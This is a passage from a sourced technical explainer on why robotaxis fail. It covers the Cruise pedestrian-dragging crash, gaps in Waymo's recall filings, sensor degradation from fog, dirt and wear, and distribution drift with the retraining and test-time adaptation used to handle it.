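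Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, but Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that it had time to stop. Exponent's own figures support Koopman. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented it, and the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that. But she landed in the robotaxi's lane at almost exactly the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. To avoid her completely, the software would have had to react instantly or, more realistically, recognise the collision in the next lane as a danger.

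Two further errors caused the dragging. The software determined where a collision had occurred from the positions of objects it had tracked just before contact. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software registered a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after this side impact the car was programmed to pull over into the outermost lane, as a minimal risk condition away from traffic. The car was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was wrongly labelled on its map, so the software did not classify the spot as a stopping place and moved the car on.

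Recognizing the woman more reliably as a person would not have changed this response, because after a collision Cruise's software already treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. The left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never identified or tracked them. Her body held the car back, and the resulting wheel slip made the software react as if the car had a malfunction. Without that reaction, the car could have dragged her up to 100 feet, Koopman notes. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again.

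Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. Most of the sequence therefore counts as a functional insufficiency, but the wrong label was a fault in the map data.

### Detected but misjudged

In all these cases, except possibly those involving the chains and gates, the car detected the relevant object or hazard. The software then misjudged what it was, where it would go, how much weight to give it, or whether it was still there. More or better sensors would have helped at some points, such as when the woman disappeared from the lidar's view. But the car in San Antonio had already detected the water, and no sensor could have corrected its judgment of how seriously to take it. These few cases can't show how common each type of error is, especially since most come from recalls that the operator explained in its own terms.

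In several cases, the car was right to stop but did not stay stopped for long enough. The car in Austin stopped for the officer but moved off too soon. The Cruise car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Waymo cars that had stopped for school buses set off again while the buses' lights were still flashing, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Restarting may be harder than stopping. A car stops when it detects a reason to stop and restarts when it no longer detects one, but a hazard may still be there, undetected by the sensors. To tell whether the road is clear, the software needs a record of what was there and evidence that it has gone. Koopman recommends that after a crash a car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian or cyclist is unambiguous, including anyone who might be underneath it. This would leave more stationary cars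 blocking traffic, a problem for which Cruise had already been criticized. Koopman suspects that this criticism encouraged the company to make its cars pull over quickly.

### Are these edge cases?

Engineers use the term "edge case" for a situation at the margins of what a system was designed to handle. In public statements, it can also imply that nobody could reasonably have planned for the event. According to Koopman, Cruise's chief executive used the term and called the crash an "extremely rare event" when defending the decision to keep the fleet on the road.

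Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police officers directing traffic are not all that uncommon, whether because of a large event or a power cut. Suppose a motorist who drives 13,000 miles a year encounters this twice a year. At the same rate, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week would encounter it more than 900 times a week. If passing traffic hid the officer in one of every hundred encounters, the officer would be hidden about nine times a week.

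Flooding is seasonal and local, but it is foreseeable in a city with heavy storms, and a yearly average understates how many cars may encounter it on one afternoon. Chains and gates are ordinary features of car parks and private roads, and sixteen collisions with them in two years are evidence of a recurring weakness in the software.

The towed pickup was more plausibly a rare case. Waymo called such a combination "exceptionally rare", and its fleet had driven just over 10 million driverless miles by the time of the recall. One event in that distance gives only a very rough estimate of the rate, but the fleet of late 2026 drives that far in about 12 days. At that scale, edge cases become a practical concern (TNW, 2026).

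How rare the Cruise crash was depends on how narrowly one describes it. Very few cars will ever have a hit-and-run driver throw a pedestrian into their path, but far more will have sensors that lose track of a person close to the bumper, such as a child who has crouched to pick up a ball. If engineers treat the crash only as a case of a thrown pedestrian, their fix could leave that child in danger.

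### Gaps in the company filings

A recall report has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it blank for the flood and entered "not reported" for the barriers, the pole and the towed truck. The defect descriptions partly explain the cause for the pole and the truck, but the one for the flood doesn't explain why the car drove on. NHTSA's reply, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), required Waymo to add a description of the final remedy to its report, but not the missing cause.

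Waymo also left out some of the consequences and circumstances. Its chronology of the flood ends with the car proceeding "at reduced speed" and doesn't mention that the water carried it away. In the crash report that appears to cover the Austin collision, Waymo wrote that its car stopped and then went ahead after cross traffic cleared. It omitted the officer's signal to the car and the blocked view, which makes the car's behaviour look much more reasonable. Operators have to submit such reports within days, and Waymo reserved the right to add to this one, but the recall that supplied the missing facts came on 19 November, more than six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

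None of the four reports on the barriers, pole, truck and flood states how many times cars handled the same situation correctly, so readers cannot calculate an error rate per encounter. The number of recalled vehicles cannot be used instead, because it includes cars with the affected software that never met the situation. The reports also don't mention whether any of the cars contacted a remote assistant for advice before the collision or the flood.

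Cruise's omissions were more serious. According to Koopman, Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA and mentioned it only in the 30-day report. Even the Exponent investigation relied on data that Cruise supplied, and the published version has pages of redactions.

Federal crash investigators can use evidence from outside the company. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, the NTSB used footage from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera. Together, the recordings showed that the girl had got out of the last of five cars waiting in line before she stepped into the road.

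## How weather, dirt and ageing weaken the sensors

Bad weather, dirt and worn parts reduce what the sensors can measure. This causes problems a stage earlier than the misjudgements described above, and in many kinds of situation at once.

### What fog, rain and darkness do

A camera needs light from an outside source and contrast between an object and its background. Fog droplets scatter some of the object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it, so distant objects fade into grey. Low sun can wash out part of the picture. At night, a small grey animal may be hard to tell from the road. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has named this as a main obstacle to running the company's robotaxis later at night, according to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı*. The Austin service originally closed at midnight, then at 10 pm for a time, and later at 11 pm.

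Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, but its pulses have to cross any fog twice. Li, Duthon and colleagues (2020), in *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?*, give a formula for the power of the returning pulse. For a given target in uniform fog, it reduces to:

*P* ∝ e^(−2*aR*) / *R*²

Here *R* is the distance to the target and *a* is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which fog removes light from the beam. The *R*² factor applies even in clear air, because reflected light spreads out. Meteorologists usually define visibility *V* as the distance at which the contrast of a black object falls to 2%. At that distance, e^(−*aV*) = 0.02, so *a* is about 3.9/*V*.

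At 100 m visibility, *a* is 0.039 per metre. For a target 50 m away, 2*aR* is 3.9 and e^(−3.9) is about 0.02, so the lidar receives about 2% of its clear-air signal. This matches the 2% in the definition because the light travels 100 m in total, 50 m each way. The calculation assumes that fog weakens the infrared laser as much as visible light. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) defines visibility by 5% contrast instead, which gives an *a* of about 3.0/*V* and a return of 5%.

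A lidar can detect a target from a weak return if it can still distinguish that return from noise. The lidar that Li and colleagues tested has a maximum range of 200 m for a target that reflects 80% of the light. If it always needs the same minimum signal, the formula gives a range of about 41 m in fog with 100 m visibility. For a dark target that reflects 10%, the range falls from 71 m to 26 m, a distance that a car at 35 mph covers in 1.7 seconds.

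Fog droplets near the lidar also reflect light. If their echo is stronger than the target's, the lidar records a point in mid-air and misses the target. Wet surfaces make this worse because a thin film of water weakens the reflection. Li and colleagues placed a car, a dummy, traffic signs and test boards at various distances in a 30-metre fog chamber. The errors in measured distance were larger in thicker fog, for more distant targets and for darker ones.

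Radar waves are about 4 mm long, at least a hundred times the diameter of the largest fog droplets, so fog barely weakens them. Raindrops are closer to that size and have more effect. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), dirt on the radar's cover also weakens the signal, and waves that bounce between several surfaces can produce ghost objects.

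### Dirt, wear and shifting mounts

Unlike fog, dirt on a lidar window stays until something removes it. Each pulse passes through the dirt twice, going out and coming back. If the dirt lets through 80% of the light each time, 64% of the signal remains. In clear air, range is proportional to the square root of the signal, so a range of 200 m drops to 160 m.

Waymo (2026) has built cleaning systems into its sixth-generation cameras and relies on lidar and radar when a camera's view is limited. In TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems*, Dolgov describes a tree branch that got caught in a car's wipers and blocked a camera lens. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

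Wear is harder to notice. A lidar's laser loses power, its light detector becomes less sensitive, and the bearings and motor of a rotating scanner wear out. Cameras develop dead pixels, and radar amplifiers can weaken. A 20% loss of laser power shortens a lidar's clear-air range by about 11%, for example from 200 m to 179 m, but the lidar may seem to work as well as ever at short distances.

Vibration and heat can also shift a sensor's alignment. If a lidar's yaw, the direction it faces from left to right, is wrong by half a degree, an object 60 m away appears in the wrong place by:

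60 m × tan(0.5°) ≈ 0.52 m

At 10 m the error is only 9 cm, so a quick check against nearby objects could miss it. At 60 m it is about half a metre, which could make a parked car appear to stick out into the lane, or a cyclist appear to be clear of it. If the camera has not shifted too, the two sensors disagree. Half a metre is roughly the width of a person, so the software may match a pedestrian's lidar points with the background next to them in the camera image.

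Little public evidence exists on how quickly sensors age in working robotaxis. *Sensors, SLAM and Long-term Autonomy*, a review from 2018, predicted that rotating lidars would wear and might need frequent servicing, but called for long-term evaluation of cameras. Eight years later, Possenti and colleagues still found that public data sets on difficult driving conditions mainly cover weather, with few examples of hardware and calibration faults. Their toolkit adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to sensor recordings. Engineers can use it to test how software copes with a weak laser, but not to find out how many lasers weaken in a year. Operators probably know this from their maintenance records, but without such data outsiders cannot tell whether a three-year-old robotaxi detects less than a new one.

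### How much detection suffers

Researchers usually score a detector by its average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as the detector finds more real objects and reports fewer false ones. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested a detector that combines camera and lidar data into an overhead view. They did not retrain it. They blurred parts of the camera images in the shape of real dirt patches, and separately deleted lidar points at random.

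| Sensors in use | Clean data | Dirty cameras | Lidar points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 35.6 | 20.9 | – |
| Lidar only | 64.7 | – | 34.1 |
| Cameras and lidar | 68.5 | 65.7 | 50.1 |

The combined detector relied mostly on lidar, so dirty cameras reduced its performance only slightly. When the lidar lost points, clean cameras made up for part of the loss.

Real weather can impair both at once. *RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on K-Radar, a set of recordings made in real fog, rain and snow. These are some of its scores for detecting cars:

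| Sensors (detector) | Normal weather | Fog | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8 | 48.8 | 37.2 |
| Camera and lidar (VPFNet) | 81.2 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Radar (RTNH) | 49.9 | 52.8 | 44.5 |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 50.5 |

Lidar far outperforms radar in normal weather but performs worse than radar in heavy snow. A detector that used both camera and lidar did no better in snow than one that used lidar alone. A second sensor is therefore a useful backup only if it still works in weather that disables the first.

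Cameras did even worse in *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026), which used a vision-language model to identify objects. With camera images, the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed or false objects, was 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow. With radar, it stayed above 0.44 in all conditions. The training data included no fog or light snow, which may explain part of the camera's low scores, but the radar versions were also trained without those conditions.

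Adding a sensor can make detection worse. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two detectors that already combined lidar and radar. They scored how well each detector located cars on an overhead map, so their scores cannot be compared with those in the table above. Where snow, rain or fog covered the whole camera image, adding the camera lowered one detector's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and the other's from 38.8 to 25.4.

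They then trained the network to estimate how reliable each part of the image was and to suppress the unreliable parts. This brought the scores on fully blocked images back to 59.0 and 38.4. On partly blocked images, the first detector scored 82.1, compared with 78.4 without a camera. The training needed labels that marked whole images as clear or blocked. When the network learned to estimate reliability from its detection errors alone, the first detector's overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4.

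Park and colleagues also allowed for small calibration errors. During training, they compared each lidar and radar measurement with a small window of the camera image instead of a single point, and kept the best match. The overall scores rose from 80.2 to 82.0 and from 70.5 to 71.0. A larger window lowered the scores because it allowed matches with the wrong objects.

### Artificial fog and real fog

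A drawback of real-weather recordings is that they do not show the same scene with and without fog. One of the lidar-radar detectors tested by Park and colleagues scored 76.8 in normal weather and 89.7 in fog. Fog is very unlikely to have improved its score, so the foggy recordings probably contained easier scenes.

Panwar and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating 666 scenes, each in clear air and in three densities of fog. Detectors trained directly on foggy images did better than those that used a separate program to remove the fog first. Training on a mixture of densities also worked better than training on a single density. Adding radar improved detection at every density, but the simulator applied no fog effects to the radar data, so this result partly reflects the assumption that fog does not affect radar.

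Deleting lidar points at random, as Kumar and colleagues did, doesn't reproduce the effects of fog. It thins out near and far objects alike, while real fog hides distant and dark objects first and adds false points close to the car. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) uses the physics of fog to recalculate each laser return, and both FogDrive and the next experiment use this method.

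Training on artificial fog, even fog based on physics, may not prepare a detector for real fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, added artificial fog to 270,000 camera images from Waymo's public data. Detectors trained on these images did better in artificial fog than a detector trained on the clear originals. But on 1,140 images of real fog, the clear-weather detector scored 6.5 out of 100 and the two fog-trained detectors scored 6.3 and 5.9. All three scores are very low, probably in part because the real images came from a different region. Human judges had found the artificial fog more realistic than an older method's in 93% of comparisons, so a realistic appearance is a poor guide to its value for training.

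A small number of real fog images helped much more. A detector trained on roughly 800 of them scored 25.5 on images held back for testing. Training first on artificial fog lowered the score to between 24.5 and 24.9. The best score with the new fog, 26.1, came only after Mohamed and Huang made the corrections at each step of the second training stage ten times larger.

Simulated lidar data may transfer better. In *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles*, Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) combined physical rules with a neural network and checked the output against recordings of real snow and rain. Detectors trained with this data performed about as well as those trained on data from real bad weather. But training data cannot replace missing measurements. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) reviews several methods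 for making lidar detection more robust and finds that they often achieve little once the weather has badly corrupted the data.

### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its production cars have no lidar. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* reported the objection that a car with one kind of sensor lacks a backup. Musk argues that the extra sensors make a car less safe. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in August 2025, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla also argues that rain, snow and dust scatter lidar and radar signals, according to TeslaMagz's *Musk Defends Decision to Drop Radar and LiDAR in Tesla Vehicles*. Both arguments rest on the idea that cameras should be enough for a network with sufficient training data, because people drive using their eyes.

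The results from Park and colleagues show that Musk's concern about conflicting sensors is reasonable, since carelessly combining sensors worked worse than using fewer. They also suggest that software can resolve such conflicts by learning which sensor to trust in each part of the scene. A blocked camera caused the poor performance, so removing the lidar and radar would have left the detector with nothing useful.

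Musk also blamed conflicting sensors for keeping Waymo off highways, but Futurism points out that Waymo had been testing on them since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Tesla's point about scattering is correct for lidar, whose score in the K-Radar comparison fell by more than half in heavy snow, but it applies much less to radar, whose score fell by about a tenth.

After Tesla switched to cameras alone, US drivers filed 107 complaints in three months about phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. They had filed 34 in the previous 22 months, according to CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars*. The increase is some evidence that conflicts with radar weren't the main cause, since removing the radar should otherwise have reduced complaints. However, the number of complaints also depends on publicity and on how many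 cars are on the road, and the software changed along with the sensors.

A better argument for Tesla is that several of the failures described earlier, such as the San Antonio flood, came from poor judgement rather than poor sensing. Dolgov accepts that cameras can roughly match a human driver and are a reasonable choice for driver assistance, but he thinks a system with weak sensors stops getting safer "way too early". Waymo found in training that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with any removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

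Waymo competes with Tesla, so it isn't neutral, but academic tests have found similar results. When Park and colleagues added lidar to a detector that used a camera and radar, its score rose from 41.5 to 66.4 overall and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow. These are small research models, and a company with far more driving data could probably get better results from its cameras.

Training on more data can help a network interpret a faint image, but it cannot help the network detect an object that left no trace in the image. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's supervised system in glare, fog and dust. An operator whose cars use only cameras can avoid such conditions by suspending service at night or in fog, but the service is then available less often. When fog or glare arrives during a trip, this works only if the car detects that its cameras are no longer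 good enough.

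## What happens when roads and traffic change after training

Drift is the growing gap between the conditions engineers built a system for and the conditions it meets. It can come from a repainted lane, a first snowfall, a new type of vehicle or a change in other drivers' habits. The operator can also cause it by sending the cars somewhere new.

### Three kinds of drift

Let *x* be the input that the system receives from its sensors and map, and *y* the correct answer, meaning the situation the car is in and the response it calls for. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines drift as a difference in a probability distribution between two points in time. *Drift Happens* (2026) distinguishes three kinds, according to what changes:

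- **The inputs, *P*(*x*).** Snow makes a familiar junction look different, but the car must still stop at the red light.
- **How common each situation is, *P*(*y*).** A city starts replacing its water pipes, so work zones make up more of the driving.
- **The right answer for a given input, *P*(*y*|*x*).** A city bans right turns on red. An empty junction with a red light looks the same as before, but a car that wants to turn right must now wait.

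According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), a change in *P*(*y*|*x*), the relationship between inputs and answers, is the hardest to deal with because no model can be robust to arbitrary changes of this kind. An operator can get around this by adding the new rule to the map, so that the input changes along with the answer, but somebody has to notice the rule first.

Drift can raise a model's error rate even when the model doesn't change. Suppose a release makes errors in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and 5% of work-zone scenes. If work zones grow from 1% to 3% of driving, its overall error rate rises from about 0.15% to 0.25%.

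| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in ordinary scenes | 99% × 0.1% = 0.099% | 97% × 0.1% = 0.097% |
| Errors in work zones | 1% × 5% = 0.050% | 3% × 5% = 0.150% |
| Overall error rate | about 0.15% | about 0.25% |

The overall rate rises by about two thirds, although the release handles each kind of scene as well as before. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, point out that falling accuracy is often misread because it can mean either that the model failed to keep up or that the data became harder. Engineers who track only the overall rate could blame the software, but separate rates for work zones and ordinary scenes would show that neither rate had changed.

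### When the stored map is out of date

A car has to compare its map with what its sensors detect to find out whether the map is still correct. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) presents the first public data set of real map changes for this task. It contains 1,043 recordings, each about 54 seconds long, from six US cities. More than 200 of the recordings include a change to lanes or pedestrian crossings.

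Lambert and Hays's method draws the stored map as it should look from the car's front camera, leaving out anything the lidar shows is hidden. It combines the drawing with the camera image and with automatic labels for features such as road surface and lane markings. A neural network then classifies the map and the scene as matching or not. Real changes were too rare for training, so they made artificial ones, for example by deleting a crossing from the map or adding a cycle lane.

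The network's accuracy was 84% on artificial changes but only 72% on real ones, where guessing would give 50%. It recognised 67% of the changed scenes and raised a false alarm in 22% of the scenes where the map was right.

False alarms are a serious problem because most of the map is right. Lambert and Hays divided the cities into squares 30 metres across and estimated that about 5.5 in every 100,000 squares a car encounters contain a change. In a million squares, the network would flag about 37 of the 55 real changes and raise about 220,000 false alarms. They concluded that such a model was still far too inaccurate to use in a car. An operator could combine reports from several cars passing the same spot, but a confusing shadow or faded line might cause the same error in all of them.

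Any one map square rarely changes, but a large fleet crosses changed squares often. At an estimated one crossing per car every 340 miles, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week would cross changed squares nearly 18,000 times. The actual number depends on how quickly the operator corrects its map and on the city. In Pittsburgh, nearly 7 in 1,000 regularly visited squares changed within five months, compared with 0.7 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. These figures exclude temporary changes such as roadworks, which are far more common.

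Later systems aim to correct the map as well as check it. *RTMap* (2025) combines change detection with a shared map that many cars update. *CleanMAP* (2025) merges only high-confidence observations into the stored map.

An outdated map does more harm when the software relies on it heavily. *NavMapFusion* (2025) describes a network that builds a detailed lane map from sensor data and a simpler navigation map. When more than 70% of the navigation map's lines were missing, the results were worse than with no map, because the network left out roads that its sensors could detect. Removing 10% of the lines at random during training made the network more robust. *Online Navigation Refinement* (2025) describes a method that matches a navigation map to lanes detected by the car. Its score fell only from 78.3 to 75.5 when 30% of the map's lines were missing.

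Both experiments removed lines from the map, which imitates a new road that the map doesn't show yet. The opposite error, a lane that the map still shows after the city has removed it, could be more dangerous because the software may try to drive there.

### Seasons, new vehicles and new signs

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained small camera-based driving models in one set of simulated conditions and then changed one condition at a time. Performance fell by about 10% from summer to autumn, 15% from summer to spring, and 31% from day to night. It fell by 85% from autumn to spring, but the one autumn-trained model they describe was trained on a single recorded drive, so lack of data may explain much of that loss.

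The effects of individual changes did not add up when the changes were combined. Moving from a rural road to a city reduced performance by 31%, but moving to a city at night reduced it by only 29%, perhaps because street lighting made edges visible again. Changing both the season from spring to summer and the time from day to night reduced it by 81%. Testing each condition separately can therefore miss the worst combinations.

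Models did much better when they used visual features from large networks already trained on internet images. The best of these succeeded in 88.5% of tests in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 57.2% for the best model without such features. But it needed about 2.4 seconds to process each image, and a car at 35 mph travels 37 metres in that time. A faster version took about 40 milliseconds per image and succeeded in 84% of tests.

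Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports that the company's cars can handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it is extending this to snowier winters. Besides affecting the sensors, as described earlier, snow hides lane markings and changes where people drive and walk, so even a car with perfect sensors would have to work out where the lanes now run.

An operator can prepare for winter with recordings from the previous one, but has no recordings of a new type of vehicle before it appears on the roads. Shared electric scooters spread quickly through American cities in the late 2010s. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but may travel at 15 mph, covering about 13 metres in two seconds while a walker covers about three. A system trained on older recordings might classify the rider as a pedestrian and predict far too short a path. Measuring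 the rider's speed would soon correct the prediction, unless the rider was just setting off.

A new sign can be hard for the software to interpret, because its shape may not show what it means. If the software ignores the sign, the car keeps driving as if the old rule applied. Published experiments mostly compare places, seasons and weather, so they give little idea of how much less reliable a fleet becomes as new vehicles and signs appear.

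### Other drivers adapt to driverless cars

People also change how they drive once they get used to robotaxis. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) reviews field studies in which human drivers followed autonomous cars more closely than human-driven ones and accepted smaller gaps. One study attributed this to drivers exploiting the autonomous cars' defensive behaviour.

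Game theory predicts the same. If a driver knows that a car will always yield, taking the gap saves time and has no downside, so it is always the best choice. As drivers learn this, more of them pull out in traffic scenes where they would once have waited. For a network that predicts other drivers' movements, this is a change in *P*(*y*|*x*).

Simulator experiments support parts of this account. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people drove significantly differently depending on whether the autonomous car yielded, did not yield or responded to them. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports on repeated encounters with an autonomous car programmed to make people slow down. The 30 in-person drivers made significantly more progress in the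 last encounter than in the first, so the car's influence had weakened. Some of the improvement may reflect practice with the simulator.

This kind of drift is unusual because the fleet causes it. If an operator makes its cars more assertive, other drivers may become more careful around them, and recordings from before the change will again be out of date. Retraining therefore cannot fix the problem permanently.

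### New cities and faster roads

When an operator expands its service, it chooses when to expose its software to new conditions. Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its earlier move onto freeways removed pedestrians and complex junctions from part of the driving, but required merging at high speed and left less time to react to sudden braking (Jacobs, *Waymo expands robotaxi service to freeways across San Francisco, LA, and Phoenix*).

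Streets, weather and vehicle hardware can all change at once. Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities* reports that riders in Denver, a city with snowy winters, would first get the Ojai, a new vehicle with Waymo's sixth-generation system. If errors increased there, Waymo would have to find out whether the streets, the weather or the new sensors were responsible.

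Researchers estimate how much a model's performance drops in a new place by training it in one location and testing it in another. Many older tests hid this drop. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) showed that common mapping data sets used some of the same streets for training and testing, so a network could score well by remembering them. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026) gives separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar streets. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, examined the same problem in whole driving models. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, and Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, tested how well models transfer between Boston and Singapore.

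| Study and measure | Trained on the test area | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| *AerialFusionMapNet*: accuracy of the lane map | 87.2 | 54.0 |
| Poh and colleagues: driving score of the model DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 |
| Wang and colleagues: successful drives in Singapore | 55% | 42% |
| Qian and colleagues: object detection in Boston | 16.5 | 10.2 |

Poh and colleagues found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM, a standard benchmark, lay within 4 metres of a training scene. They re-split the data so that training and test areas hardly overlapped, trained each model on both splits, and compared the results on 7,941 scenes that neither split had used for training. Three camera-based models scored between 3.4 and 6.1 points lower out of 100 when trained on the new split. A model that received only the car's own motion, and so couldn't recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

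Nearly all of DiffusionDrive's loss came from places that the original training drives had passed, where the gap was 6.9 points, compared with 0.7 elsewhere. The share of scenes in which it failed completely rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. Models trained on the original data drew roads that no camera could see, so they had evidently memorised parts of the cities.

This memory could also become a problem in a familiar city. If a network has memorised a junction's layout, its memory goes out of date when the city rebuilds the junction. Engineers can correct a stored map directly, but they have to retrain a network to remove an old layout from its parameters. The experiment didn't include rebuilt junctions, so it is uncertain how much a network would keep relying on the old layout.

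The evidence on memorisation is mixed. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from a model's training data and found no loss on a benchmark that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues later tried this with two other models, testing them on the original recordings, and both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. They leave open whether the same effect would appear on re-rendered scenes.

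In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the model trained in Boston failed in Singapore mostly by leaving the road. Singapore has different road layouts and drives on the left. The researchers then had copies of the model practise driving among one another in a simulator with Singapore's maps, without any recordings of local drivers. The success rate rose to between 87% and 94%. The same practice on Boston's maps helped much less, so the model needed experience of the new layout, not just more training. However, the simulator supplied the positions of roads and vehicles directly, so the model did not have to recognise them in an unfamiliar city.

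Qian and colleagues tested recognition in Boston using a model trained on data from Singapore. Their figures probably overstate how much performance drops in a new city, because the comparison model had more than twice as much training data and seems to have trained on some of the Boston scenes used in the test. Using artificial Boston-style images in training raised the Singapore model's detection score from 10.2 to 13.1.

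Training on a larger data set doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) trained three models on Waymo's large set of recorded vehicle movements. All three predicted movements poorly in a smaller data set from another developer. The model with the most built-in assumptions about motion transferred best.

### Research models and working fleets

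All these losses come from research models that were not retrained before the test, except in experiments on adaptation. Waymo, by contrast, spent several months mapping roads and training its system before its Denver launch, and its first driverless rides there were for employees only, according to Hindustan Times. A six-point loss on NAVSIM therefore doesn't mean that a robotaxi becomes 6% less reliable when it enters a new city.

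The experiments are better evidence of what would happen if an operator stopped maintaining its software. Crash counts from working fleets cannot isolate the effect of drift, because they also reflect new releases, map corrections and expansion. An operator could separate some of these effects by running an old release on new recordings. If the old release made more errors than it did on recordings from its own time, conditions would have become harder for it. Running the current release on the same new recordings would show how much of the loss retraining had made up. Operators have the recordings they need but have not published such a comparison.

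### Retraining at the right time

Retraining on recent data is the usual remedy for drift. An operator can retrain on a fixed schedule or only after detecting a change in the data. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), retraining only when drift appeared cut costs by about 73% compared with continuous retraining, with a modest loss of accuracy. The study used tabular data for predicting risk, not records of driving, where a missed change could do much more harm.

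Waiting for a signal also works better for some kinds of drift than for others. A computer can detect that camera images look different without being given the right response to any of them. If the images look the same but the right response has changed, as with the ban on turning right on red, the operator needs evidence from outcomes, such as a traffic fine or a complaint.

Engineers cannot simply replace old data with new, because a network trained only on the past six months of data would have no recent examples of snow when winter begins. Retraining can also break behaviour that used to be correct, so each new release needs testing. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) presents an alternative that leaves the trained model unchanged and adds records of earlier failures to a memory, which the model can use in similar situations.

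### Updating the software while the car drives

Fog or a change of light can arrive within minutes, too quickly for retraining. In test-time adaptation, the model adjusts some of its parameters during use. It has no correct answers to learn from at that point, so the adjustments have to rely on other signals.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, use two signals to update a driving model while it is in use. One is the uncertainty of the model's perception, which each update is meant to reduce. The other is the difference between where the model predicted the car would be and where it went. An update changes only about 0.1% of the parameters and takes 20 milliseconds on average.

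A model that adapts by reducing its own uncertainty can reinforce its own errors. Suppose it gives a 60% probability that a pale barrier is open road. Adaptation could raise this to 70%, although the answer is wrong. The model then processes the next image with the altered parameters, and the error can grow. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, concludes that neither reducing uncertainty nor training a model on its own labels is reliable under severe drift.

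Fang and colleagues limit the damage in two ways. They keep the parameters close to a running average of earlier values and reject an update if it would have made the previous prediction of the car's position worse. Heavy artificial noise in the camera images raised one model's predicted collision rate from 0.29% to 0.95%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.72%. Without the rejection step, the rate was 0.96%, slightly higher than with no adaptation. For a different model in one stretch of driving, adapting without the safeguards increased the accuracy loss caused by the noise by 27.5%, while adapting with them reduced it by 25.8%.

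These results don't yet show that a robotaxi could safely update itself for days. The main driving tests reset the parameters after each short scene, and they used noise, simulated weather and similar disturbances rather than altered roads. In the recordings, the position signal could reveal a bad plan because the car's actual path came from outside the model. When the model drives, the car follows the model's own plan, so even a plan to enter the wrong lane may match the car's path perfectly. Fang and colleagues show a simulated drive in which the adapting model was in control and avoided a collision, but much longer tests would be needed to assess the risk that the model confirms its own mistakes.

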